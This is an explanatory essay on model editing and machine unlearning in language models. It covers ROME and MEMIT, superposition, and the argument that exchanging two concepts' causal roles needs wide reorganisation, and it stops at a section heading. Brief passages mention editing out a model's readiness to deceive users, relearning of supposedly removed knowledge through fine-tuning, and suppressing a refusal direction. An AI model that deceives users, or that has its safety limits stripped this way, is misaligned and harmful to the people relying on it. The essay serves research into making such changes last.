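# Can a local edit change what a concept does in a neural network?

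## Editing, unlearning and a concept's causal role

Model editing and machine unlearning are methods for changing one thing that a trained neural network knows or does while leaving the rest of the network alone. Editing usually replaces one piece of knowledge with another, and unlearning tries to remove one. Both exist because retraining a large language model from scratch is very expensive, and developers often have reason to want a small change, such as when a fact goes out of date, the model can recite someone's private address, a publisher sues, or testers find that the model can help build a weapon.

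In the standard example, from *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed a single weight matrix in GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit also changed the model's responses to related prompts. Its response to a prompt about travelling from Berlin to the tower suggested a train to Rome, and it continued "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with the Vatican.

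If the model treated the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, its other answers should change too. It should omit the tower from a list of sights in Paris and mention it when asked about the landmarks of Rome, even if the question never names it. It should take "the famous tower in Paris" to mean some other tower, or none, and its history of the 1889 World's Fair would also have to change. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports informal tests of this kind, mostly on the smaller model GPT-2. The edit worked only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". Without them, the model still brought up the Colosseum when prompted about Rome, and still placed the tower in Paris when prompted about Paris. So the edit changed how the model responds to the tower's name but left most of its geography unchanged.

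### Inside a transformer

GPT-2, GPT-J and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes with two sorts of numbers. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes its activations afresh each time it runs. At each token position it keeps one long vector of activations, and a stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, a small network that works on each position separately. If *h* is the vector at one position, *a* the output of attention and *m* the output of the MLP, a layer computes

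*h* (new) = *h* (old) + *a* + *m*

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each layer reads from the stream with a linear projection, and whatever it adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds its negative. A pattern that appears early in the stack can therefore have dozens of readers, meaning later components whose output depends on it. Each reader picks up the pattern through its own weights, which greatly affects what an edit in one place can do.

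Most work on editing assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this vector space. The further *h* extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and a reader can measure it by taking an inner product. This is an approximation. Researchers have found the days of the week laid out on a circle, for instance, which takes two dimensions. Nor do the directions generally line up with single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn a large stock of directions and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. (Neurons may be less hopeless than many assumed: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as these learned directions do.)

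A space with *m* dimensions can hold at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks can store more than *m* concepts by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most concepts are absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so each pair has an inner product of −½. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the readings for the three concepts are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU, a common nonlinearity, sets negative numbers to zero, which gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

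Now suppose the second concept is present with strength 1 and somebody adds the first by hand, also with strength 1. The readings become ½, ½ and −1. The second concept has lost half its strength although nobody edited it, and the first has only half the strength intended. This is called entanglement, which means that the representations overlap, so changing one changes others.

Rearranging the directions cannot remove the problem, since for *d* directions of unit length in *m* dimensions the squared overlaps must add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*, but it can spread the overlap across many pairs. Shi and colleagues also give a lower bound on the largest single overlap, which stays below 0.016 with 4,096 dimensions, the width of GPT-J. If the overlap were spread that evenly, an edit could disturb many concepts very slightly. It is unclear how close real language models come to such an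 even spread, and *Toy Models of Superposition* is cautious about extending its results beyond toy networks.

### What a concept does

A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something, and its causal role consists of what causes it and what it affects. For a representation of the Eiffel Tower, the causes include the tower's English name, its French name, a description of it, and perhaps a mention of Paris in a text about sightseeing. The representation affects every part of the network that uses it and, through those parts, the text that the model writes.

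A concept's role in a network depends little on which vector represents it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Each concept would keep its role even though its direction had changed. An edit changes a concept's role only if it changes some of the links between the concept's representation and the rest of the network.

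Finding such links takes an intervention. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a concept on six levels. The lowest-level claim is that a decoder can recover the concept from the activations, which can be true even if the network never uses it. The fifth level, "causal deployment", is the closest to a causal role and requires that intervening on the concept changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, answered 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding a harmful intent to the prompts cut its accuracy to 48.1%. When researchers then suppressed a single learned direction associated with refusal, accuracy rose to 93%. This is good evidence that the direction helps to carry the effect of a harmful-sounding request through to the answer. The researchers reported no broad check of other behaviour, so the result doesn't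 show what else the direction does.

### Outputs, associations and roles

People who want to change a concept may have different goals. The least demanding is to change an output. A filter could do this by replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in answers about the Eiffel Tower, and so could training the model to recite one new sentence. Meng, Bau and colleagues distinguish this "saying" from "knowing" in the later version of their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. When they edited attention late in GPT-2 XL's computation, the model gave the new answer fairly well on the original prompt but failed completely on paraphrases. Edits to an MLP in the middle layers carried over to paraphrases.

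Those middle-layer edits change a stored association. They rewrite what one MLP returns for the subject's name, so the subject and relation (the Eiffel Tower and its location) now lead to a new object. The wording around the name can vary, but the name, or something very near it in the vector space, still has to appear.

Changing what a concept does wherever the network uses it is a much larger task. *But is it really in Rome?* describes an edit after which GPT-2 gave cow dung instead of milk as the source of cheese. The edit had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it sometimes changed the answers for cheddar, feta and gouda. It therefore missed part of the concept while also affecting words other than "cheese", which is roughly what one would expect of a change to a region of the vector space around one token. A role exchange, after which each of two representations has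 the effects that the other had, is harder still, and there is an argument that it requires wide reorganisation of the network.

The choice among these aims matters for AI safety. Developers want to remove a dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons, or alter a disposition, such as a readiness to deceive users, without retraining the whole model. Changing the output may be enough if people can use a chatbot only through its developer's website, but it gives little protection once others have the weights and can remove an output filter or train the model further. Even changing an association is not enough to alter a disposition, because a model that stops deceiving people only when the prompt mentions deception will still deceive them the rest of the time.

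It can also be hard to say what the change should cover. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", ask whether a model meant to forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or much of its chemistry knowledge as well. No editing technique can settle that question, so someone has to decide it before the edit is made.

### Means of changing a network

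A weight edit is a lasting change to chosen parameters, which researchers either compute directly or produce by restricted training. An activation intervention changes the network's internal state during one run, for example by adding a direction to the residual stream or deleting one from it. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the next run is normal unless someone intervenes again. Activation interventions are therefore well suited to finding out what a representation does, but they are a weak way to remove knowledge, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the intervention.

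Researchers disagree about which goal the word "unlearning" refers to. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve it for producing a model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained from the start on a training set *D* without a precisely specified part of it, the forget set *F*. By this standard, teaching a model to refuse, scrambling its activations on certain topics and overwriting a fact do not count as unlearning. Much of the literature defines the word more loosely. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe the aim as removing the influence of a target, which may be a fact or a skill, while preserving other capabilities.

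The strict definition is useful because it provides a reference model to compare against. It is awkward to apply to dangerous abilities because, as Xu and colleagues observe, nobody may know which training documents an ability came from. In the looser sense, unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability. Both papers distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it, which blocks its use but leaves it in place.

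### Four tests of an edit

Whether the target changes is the easiest thing to measure, either from the probability of the new answer or from failures on questions about the removed material, but the results are easy to misread. Yoon and colleagues note that a model retrained without the forgotten text may still give partly correct answers about it. A model that refuses every question gets a better forgetting score, even though it resembles the retrained model less than one that gives such partly correct answers.

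Propagation is the degree to which a change carries through to whatever depends on it. Meng and colleagues built a collection of 21,919 false statements with matching test prompts. For the Eiffel Tower, the model has to complete "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" and, in another prompt, say where to eat lunch nearby, which requires it to combine the new location with other knowledge. It can be unclear how far a change should carry. For example, if a model is made to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* treats such puzzles as cases of belief revision, the problem of how to adjust a body of beliefs to fit a new one. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without finding a neat solution.

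Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated knowledge and behaviour unchanged. After the Rome edit, the Louvre should still be in Paris. A crude edit that raised the probability of "Rome" everywhere would pass the tests on the tower but fail the one on the Louvre. An edit can also cause damage very different from the concept it targets. Cassano and colleagues, whose experiments Shi and colleagues review, used learned directions to erase concepts from image generators. An AI judge found visible flaws in 43% to 61% of the resulting pictures, compared with 1% or 2% for the unedited generators.

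Selective edits are still possible. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions but had learned to rely on their gender. They switched off 55 learned directions that a human reader judged irrelevant to profession. In the small language model Pythia-70M, this raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random directions did not change it. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised it only from 18.2% to 50.0%.

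The remaining test is whether the change lasts under further training. Meng and colleagues asked that a good edit override the old fact, carry over to related facts and leave unrelated ones alone, but they did not ask that it last. When the goal is to remove knowledge, this is often the most informative test. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a little additional fine-tuning exposed knowledge that a model had supposedly lost, and other work in which storing the weights at lower precision was enough to expose it. Recovering knowledge through a little further training is called relearning. When it happens quickly, the most likely explanation is that the knowledge was still there, but a model that never had it might also learn it fast from related material. The fair comparison is therefore with how fast a model trained without that knowledge from the start learns it.

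## The argument that exchanging two causal roles takes wide reorganisation

Philosophers asked what a surgeon could achieve by making one precise change to a brain long before anyone could edit a language model. Daniel Dennett's *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975) discussed the idea that brains store beliefs as something like written sentences. In a later talk, Big Think's *Why We Can’t Think Outside the Belief Box*, Dennett tested the idea with a thought experiment. If the idea were right, the brain would hold a large library of sentences, and knowing that giraffes are mammals would mean having a mental word for "giraffe" joined to one for "mammal". A skilled enough surgeon could then add a new sentence.

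Dennett imagines a surgeon who gives you the belief that you have an older brother living in Cleveland. When somebody asks whether you have any siblings, you mention the brother. But when they ask for his name, you can't answer, because the surgeon added only the one belief.

You may invent details, saying that your brother is called Alfonso, drives a taxi and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, fill gaps in this way. In that case the surgeon has wired in something that produces many beliefs. Or you may remember that you have no brother and wonder why you said you did, in which case the supposed belief disappeared as soon as you thought about it. Dennett also imagines a patient who keeps repeating the sentence mechanically, even in the form "I'm an only child and I have an older brother living in Cleveland". Nobody would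 conclude that this patient believes in the brother. The edited GPT-2 that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome only when a prompt named the tower behaved much like this patient, and researchers now use follow-up questions similar to Dennett's to test how deeply a language model holds an implanted fact.

Dennett concludes that beliefs come in systems, a view known as holism, which some theorists still reject. Holism concerns what counts as a belief and doesn't settle how much the surgeon would have to change. In the Alfonso case the surgeon may have changed very little, and the patient may have made up the rest using ordinary powers of invention. The surgeon also only adds a belief, leaving the patient's belief about being an only child in place to compete with it, whereas an exchange of roles would have to deal with both.

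### Crossed wires for pain and itch

Jaegwon Kim's cross-wired brain, from a 2011 textbook on the philosophy of mind, comes closer to an exchange. Kim uses it against functionalism, the view that a state is a pain because of its causal role: injuries cause it, and it causes wincing, complaining and a wish for it to stop. *An Attempted Defence of Functionalism Against the Cross-wired Brain Thought Experiment*, a student essay from 2021, retells the story. A mad neurosurgeon kidnaps a sleeping person, finds the circuits for pain and itching, and swaps both their inputs and their outputs. The next morning the victim stubs a toe. The signal goes to the old itch circuit, which now drives the cursing and hopping, so the victim behaves as anyone would. Kim asks what the victim feels. If the answer is an itch, then a state can play the whole role of pain without feeling like pain, and functionalism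 has left something out.

The rewiring story shows clearly that a surgeon can cross both sides of two circuits and leave behaviour unchanged. It gives no reason to think that a surgeon could find two such circuits, because it assumes that they exist and have clear boundaries. According to the student essay, following the pain receptors forwards through every neuron they can set off would take in a large part of the brain, and following the muscles backwards would do the same. Keeping only the neurons on both lists leaves fewer, but there are still several candidate circuits, some with short loops and some with long ones, and the surgeon needs another rule for deciding which neurons belong to the circuit. The essay also notes that the two outputs may not be separate, since we use the same muscles to pull a hand away from a blade and from a stinging needle.

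Pain has effects besides cursing. People remember it, dread it and recognise it in others. If the surgeon crossed the wires to the muscles but not the ones to memory, the patient would act as if in pain and later remember an itch. Arnold Zuboff makes a related point in *What Is a Mind?*, while defending functionalism. Suppose somebody replaces the left half of your visual cortex with a gadget that sends the rest of the brain exactly the impulses it would have received anyway. The rest of the brain would carry on as before. If the gadget had turned red into blue for you, the new colours would clash with your visual memories and with the other half of your visual field, yet you could never notice or mention the clash. Zuboff finds this absurd. An inversion without consequences would have to be total, covering memory and imagination as well as sight. The argument may not settle anything about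 experience, but the part about wiring is sound. The gadget is a large physical change that alters no causal role outside itself, so the size of a physical change is a poor guide to the size of the change in roles.

Zuboff also describes a real case in which only part of the brain loses access to a representation. After a lesion between the visual cortex and the speech centre, a patient may report being blind, or describe something that isn't there, yet still walk around and handle objects by sight, because vision still guides movement but not speech. A partial exchange in a network could produce a similar mismatch between its parts.

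### Relabelling and exchange

Kim's surgeon has four options, and only two of them change what the victim does.

| Wires crossed | A stubbed toe activates | The victim |
|---|---|---|
| None | the pain circuit | curses and hops |
| Inputs and outputs | the itch circuit | curses and hops |
| Outputs only | the pain circuit | scratches |
| Inputs only | the itch circuit | scratches |

Crossing both sides amounts to relabelling, because the circuits trade places but the pattern of causes and effects stays the same. One can also relabel without surgery, by using different names. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) compare this to swapping the *x* and *y* axes under a triangle, which doesn't change its angles or the ratios of its sides. Similarly, an engineer may call a high voltage 1 or 0, and the same voltage still opens the same gate. Ma and Kanai extend the point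 to neural networks, where different observers may interpret an activation differently, but its influence on later activations is a fact about the network. Their paper is about consciousness, but the distinction holds for any mechanism.

The same thing takes one line of algebra. Let *E* stand for everything that turns inputs into representations, *D* for everything that turns representations into behaviour, and *P* for the operation that swaps representations A and B. The original network computes *DE*. Swapping twice restores the original, so *PP* = *I*, the operation that does nothing. Crossing both sides then gives

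(*DP*)(*PE*) = *DE*

while crossing one side gives *DPE*, which is in general a different function. Rotating a transformer's entire residual stream, matrices included, is a relabelling in this sense. An exchange requires a swap on one side only.

It also follows that (*DP*)*E* and *D*(*PE*) are the same function, so nobody could tell from behaviour alone whether an editor had rewired everything that reads A and B or everything that writes them. A single swap between the writers and the readers would have the same effect, as long as everything passes through that point.

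### The argument in steps

The case for wide reorganisation is that, in a trained network, not everything does.

1. A concept usually has many readers.
2. The readers do not all receive it by one route. The network may write the concept in several layers or at several token positions, and some components may work from clues that imply the concept without using its own vector.
3. The concept's direction overlaps with the directions of other concepts.
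4. In a full exchange, every component that responded to A comes to respond as it did to B, and the reverse, while all other concepts keep the effects they had.
5. Because of premise 2, a change at one place leaves some readers on the old role. Because of premise 3, it also disturbs third concepts.
6. A full exchange therefore takes coordinated changes across much of the network.

Premise 1 gives the conclusion little support by itself, because if a thousand components all read one vector, one crossing is enough for all of them. The argument depends mainly on the routes and the overlap, and on how much of each there is. Step 6 also does not follow from step 5, because even if one change is too few, a small number, such as three, might be enough.

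### A worked example

Suppose that 100 components read concept A, 60 from one shared vector and 40 by other routes. If an editor swaps A and B in the shared vector, the 60 components will respond to A as if it were B, while the other 40 will respond as before.

The effect on the model's output depends on how the network combines the readers' contributions. Suppose each of 100 readers adds one point to an answer, and the model gives the answer with the most points. If the edit moves 60 readers to the new answer, the new answer wins by 60 to 40, and a test using only this question shows complete success. A question that depends on the other 40 readers still gets the old answer. The new answer is also less secure than the old one was, because if a change in wording or a little more training moved 11 readers back, the old answer would win by 51 to 49. The 60–40 split can even change within a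 single run, since later components sometimes compensate for a disturbed one, an effect called self-repair.

If the 40 share a second vector, one more swap completes the exchange, but if each has its own source, the editor needs 40 more. Both networks satisfy premises 1 and 2, but only the second comes close to needing the wide reorganisation that the argument concludes is necessary.

The overlap premise allows a similar calculation. Give concepts A and B the directions *a* = (1, 0, 0) and *b* = (0, 1, 0), and let a third concept have the direction *c* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, and *c* has an overlap of 0.6 with *a* and none with *b*. Swapping A and B means swapping the first two coordinates of every vector, which turns *c* into (0, 0.6, 0.8). A reader that measures the third concept along its old direction now gets

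0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

where it used to get 1. The third concept has lost over a third of its strength, though nobody meant to touch it. It has also begun to register as B, with a strength of 0.6, where before it registered as A.

With *a* and *b* at right angles, the general rule is simple. If the third concept overlaps with *a* by α and with *b* by β, its reading after the swap is

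1 − (α − β)²

The loss grows with the square of the difference, so an overlap of 0.1 with *a* and none with *b* gives a loss of 1%. There is no loss if a concept overlaps equally with both. With 4,096 dimensions and overlaps spread as evenly as possible, α and β would each be at most about 0.016 in size, and the loss would be about 0.1% even if they had opposite signs.

The square slightly understates the effect, however, because it describes only components that read along *c* itself. The vector as a whole moves by √2 times |α − β|, or 14% of its length for an overlap of 0.1, and a component that relies on the third concept's faint resemblance to A will be affected more. Overlaps in a language model may also be very uneven. Related concepts probably overlap more than unrelated ones, so swapping Paris and Rome would most affect concepts like the Louvre and the Colosseum. Whether that counts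 as damage depends partly on what the editor wanted. If Paris is to have the role of Rome, a thorough exchange may require some change in what follows from "the Louvre", and the overlap would then help the editor.

### How wide is wide?

A critic could deny that the 40 readers are typical. A transformer's layers all communicate through one residual stream, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a privileged set of representations within it serves both verbal report and flexible reasoning. If most of the readers that matter draw on this set, a swap there could reach them together. Experiments that exchange one concept for another inside a running Claude model test this. But the paper also describes a much larger volume of automatic processing beneath this set, and some of the 40 readers may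 be there.

Another reply is that most of a concept's possible readers may do nothing noticeable with it, even though they are connected to it. Arora and colleagues used their finding about sparse neurons to trace such circuits from end to end, neuron by neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured the sparseness in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. On every run they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen MLPs, and the model's loss, the usual measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

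A small proportion can still be a large number of neurons. The experiment left intact one further MLP that processes every token, and inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when this MLP is included. The post then counts how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Three other families show the same pattern, though less steeply.

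Neither count measures how many readers one concept has. The 286,000 neurons do everything the model needs for a token, including grammar, and most of them probably have nothing to do with any particular concept. The counts could also miss important readers, because a small rise in average loss can hide a large rise on the rare tokens where a particular concept matters. The sparseness results do support the reply, since they show that most activations on a given token are dispensable, but a concept could still have five important readers or five thousand.

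The third reply is that an exchange has wide effects, but the change to the weights may still be small. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. This vector is one column of a weight matrix. In GPT-J it has 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the model's parameters, and rewriting them changes what every later layer receives whenever the neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap used such vectors to steer open models about as well as steering methods that need training.

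A swap is compact in the same way. For *a* and *b* of length 1 and at right angles, it is the matrix

*P* = *I* − (*a* − *b*)(*a* − *b*)ᵀ

which reverses the direction *a* − *b* and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. To build the swap into a reader with weights *W*, an editor replaces *W* with *WP*. This alters *W* by a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change that a matrix can undergo short of none. GPT-J has 28 layers, each with four matrices that read from the stream, so the editor would have to alter more than a hundred matrices. Yet the two vectors *a* and *b*, 8,192 numbers in all, determine every one of those alterations. Somebody who counts the places changed would call this a wide reorganisation, and somebody who counts the information needed to specify it would call it tiny. I suspect that a good deal of disagreement over the conclusion comes down to this choice.

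The compact recipe can undo itself, because attention often copies a concept from one token to another. An attention head with the swap built in reads *a* as *b* and writes *b* at the new position. The next edited component reads that *b* as *a*, so after two steps the concept is back in its old role. To avoid this, the editor could exempt the components that merely copy, or make the swap once, where the concept first enters the stream. Both require knowing which components introduce the concept, which pass it on and which act on it. So although the recipe contains few numbers, working out where to apply them may require understanding much of the network.

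### Whether neurons have one main job

Much of the original evidence for overlap came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to produce some of that evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread it. The example that introduced superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover the car. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. A pattern that nothing uses has no effects, so the dog neurons were not carrying the concept of a car to anything else.

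For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models explain part of the difference, but the 90% figure also depends on judgement. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one job depends on which weak responses are counted and how broadly a job is defined. Cammarata presents the 90% as a rough indication, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check it.

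Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues reach a similar view by tracing what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons have a single or dominant function, although some have several unrelated ones. Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions work best for strong activations, which the model also depends on most.

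Cammarata suggests that neurons come to detect several things by extending what they already detect. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair. If this is right, an edit to a neuron will mostly affect concepts related to the one it targets. These side effects are easier to predict than arbitrary ones, and an editor can test for them. But someone who wanted to change only the role of the *Titanic* would still have to check whether the edit changed how the network treats other ships.

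Premise 3, however, concerns directions in the residual stream, which can overlap even if each neuron has only one job. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination, arguing that compression is needed much more in the stream and that overlap everywhere would create too much interference for the network to compute reliably. A simple count supports the claim about the stream. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 neurons, so nearly 459,000 neurons write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, and their output vectors must overlap. The minimum overlap, about 0.016 for a typical pair, would do a swap very little harm, so the premise supports the argument only where the overlaps are much larger.

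Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This gives some support to the compact recipe, which relies on *a* and *b* standing for the same concepts throughout.

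A neuron with one clear output can still contribute to the recall of several facts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" to the stream both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An editor who rewrote the neuron to change the Gospel author's name could change the program's name as well. A clear output doesn't prevent this interference, because the two facts share a word.

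Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall facts through several routes, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These findings therefore weaken the premise about overlap, at least for neurons, and directly support the premise about routes. But making a model get a fact wrong is a different task from giving it a new answer. The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome rewrote one matrix and outweighed the old answer without having to shut down every route that led to Paris.

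## Rewriting one fact in the weights

The edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in a GPT model used a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng and colleagues built it to test a hypothesis about where GPT models store facts. They first looked for the part of the network that supplies a fact, then rewrote that part and checked whether the model's answers changed. The edits worked, but later researchers have disputed whether their success is evidence of where the facts were stored.

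### Tracing a fact to a layer

Causal tracing finds the right part by running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model answers "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add enough random noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle" that the model usually stops answering correctly. In the third, they add noise again but restore one internal vector from the normal run, at one token and one layer. If the model answers "Seattle" again, that vector carried much of the information needed for the answer.

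Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. At that token, restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention layers recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

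### A matrix as a store of keys and values

Each MLP has two weight matrices. The first turns the residual stream vector into the activations of a large set of neurons. The second, *W*, turns those activations into the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. ROME changes only *W*, which it treats as a lookup table. The neuron activations for a subject's name are a key, *k*, and the output *Wk* is a value, *v*, which encodes the information the layer stores about that subject. If the columns of a matrix *K* are all the keys the layer has learned, and the columns of *V* are their values, training has found the *W* that brings *WK* as close as possible to *V*.

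Changing a fact takes a new key, *k*∗, and a new value, *v*∗. To get *k*∗, Meng and colleagues put 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and average the neuron activations at the name's last token, so that the key doesn't depend on one context. To get *v*∗, an optimiser keeps all the weights fixed and adjusts the MLP's output vector at that token until the model completes the prompt with "Rome". The objective also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

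The new matrix, *W*′, must return *v*∗ for *k*∗ and should otherwise fit the old table as closely as possible. The solution is

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

The matrix *C* = *KK*ᵀ records how active the neurons are, singly and together, in ordinary text. The researchers estimate it from Wikipedia. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The difference *v*∗ − *Wk*∗ is the gap between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number that scales this gap. It cancels when *W*′ multiplies *k*∗, so the result is *Wk*∗ + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) = *v*∗, the output the editor wants.

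The formula comes from ordinary least squares. The old matrix satisfies *WC* = *VK*ᵀ. Requiring the new matrix to store the new pair adds one term, so that *W*′*C* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by *C*⁻¹ gives the update.

The same algebra shows what happens to every other input. For a key *k*, the edit changes the layer's output by

(*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) × (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k* / (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗

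The first factor is the same for all inputs, so the edit always shifts the layer's output along the same line, and only the size and sign of the shift vary. The shift is large for keys that resemble *k*∗ and close to zero for most others.

*C*⁻¹ makes resemblance to *k*∗ count for less in neurons that are more active in ordinary text. If a layer has two unrelated neurons, with average squared activations of 4 and 1 in ordinary text, and *k*∗ is (1, 1), then *C*⁻¹*k*∗ is (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. An input that activates only the first neuron, with strength 1, gets 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the full push, and one that activates only the second gets 80%. Splitting the push evenly would also have given *k*∗ the right output, but it would have disturbed ordinary text more, because the first neuron is more active there.

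In GPT-J, *W* has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. The update can change all 67 million entries, but two vectors with a total of 20,480 numbers determine it, so it is compact to specify, like the swap matrix in the argument about role exchange. But the update changes only one layer's output for one key, and it leaves all the weights that read from the residual stream unchanged.

### How well the edits work

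Meng and colleagues tested 2,000 of their false statements in GPT-J, making one edit at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.1% of the paraphrases. The true answer remained more probable for 78.9% of similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited prompts, but the true answer remained more probable for only 10.3% of the similar subjects. Fine-tuning with a cap on the size of the weight changes preserved the facts about similar subjects but succeeded on only 47.9% of paraphrases.

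The generated text is also consistent with a real but limited change. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy and astrophysics. Some competing methods caused the model to describe Millikan as a medical scientist too.

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, MEMIT searches for a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the stream vector at layer 8. It then edits the six layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains,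 and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT measures the activations again after editing each layer, because each edit changes the input to later layers.

Within a layer, MEMIT inserts all the facts at once by adding

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to *W*. The columns of *K*₁ are the new keys, and those of *R* are the gaps between the outputs the editor wants and the present ones. *C*₀ plays the part that *C* plays in ROME, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how much weight old associations get against new ones. ROME forces the new pair to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts small errors on the new facts to protect the old ones.

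After MEMIT made 10,000 edits in GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of the paraphrases, and the true answer remained more probable for 73.7% of similar subjects. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level. MEMIT's run took 7.4 hours, or less than three seconds per fact.

These results support using direct editing to change many specific answers with little compute. Both methods can damage a model's other abilities, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that newer methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced this damage.

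### Whether an edit shows where a fact was

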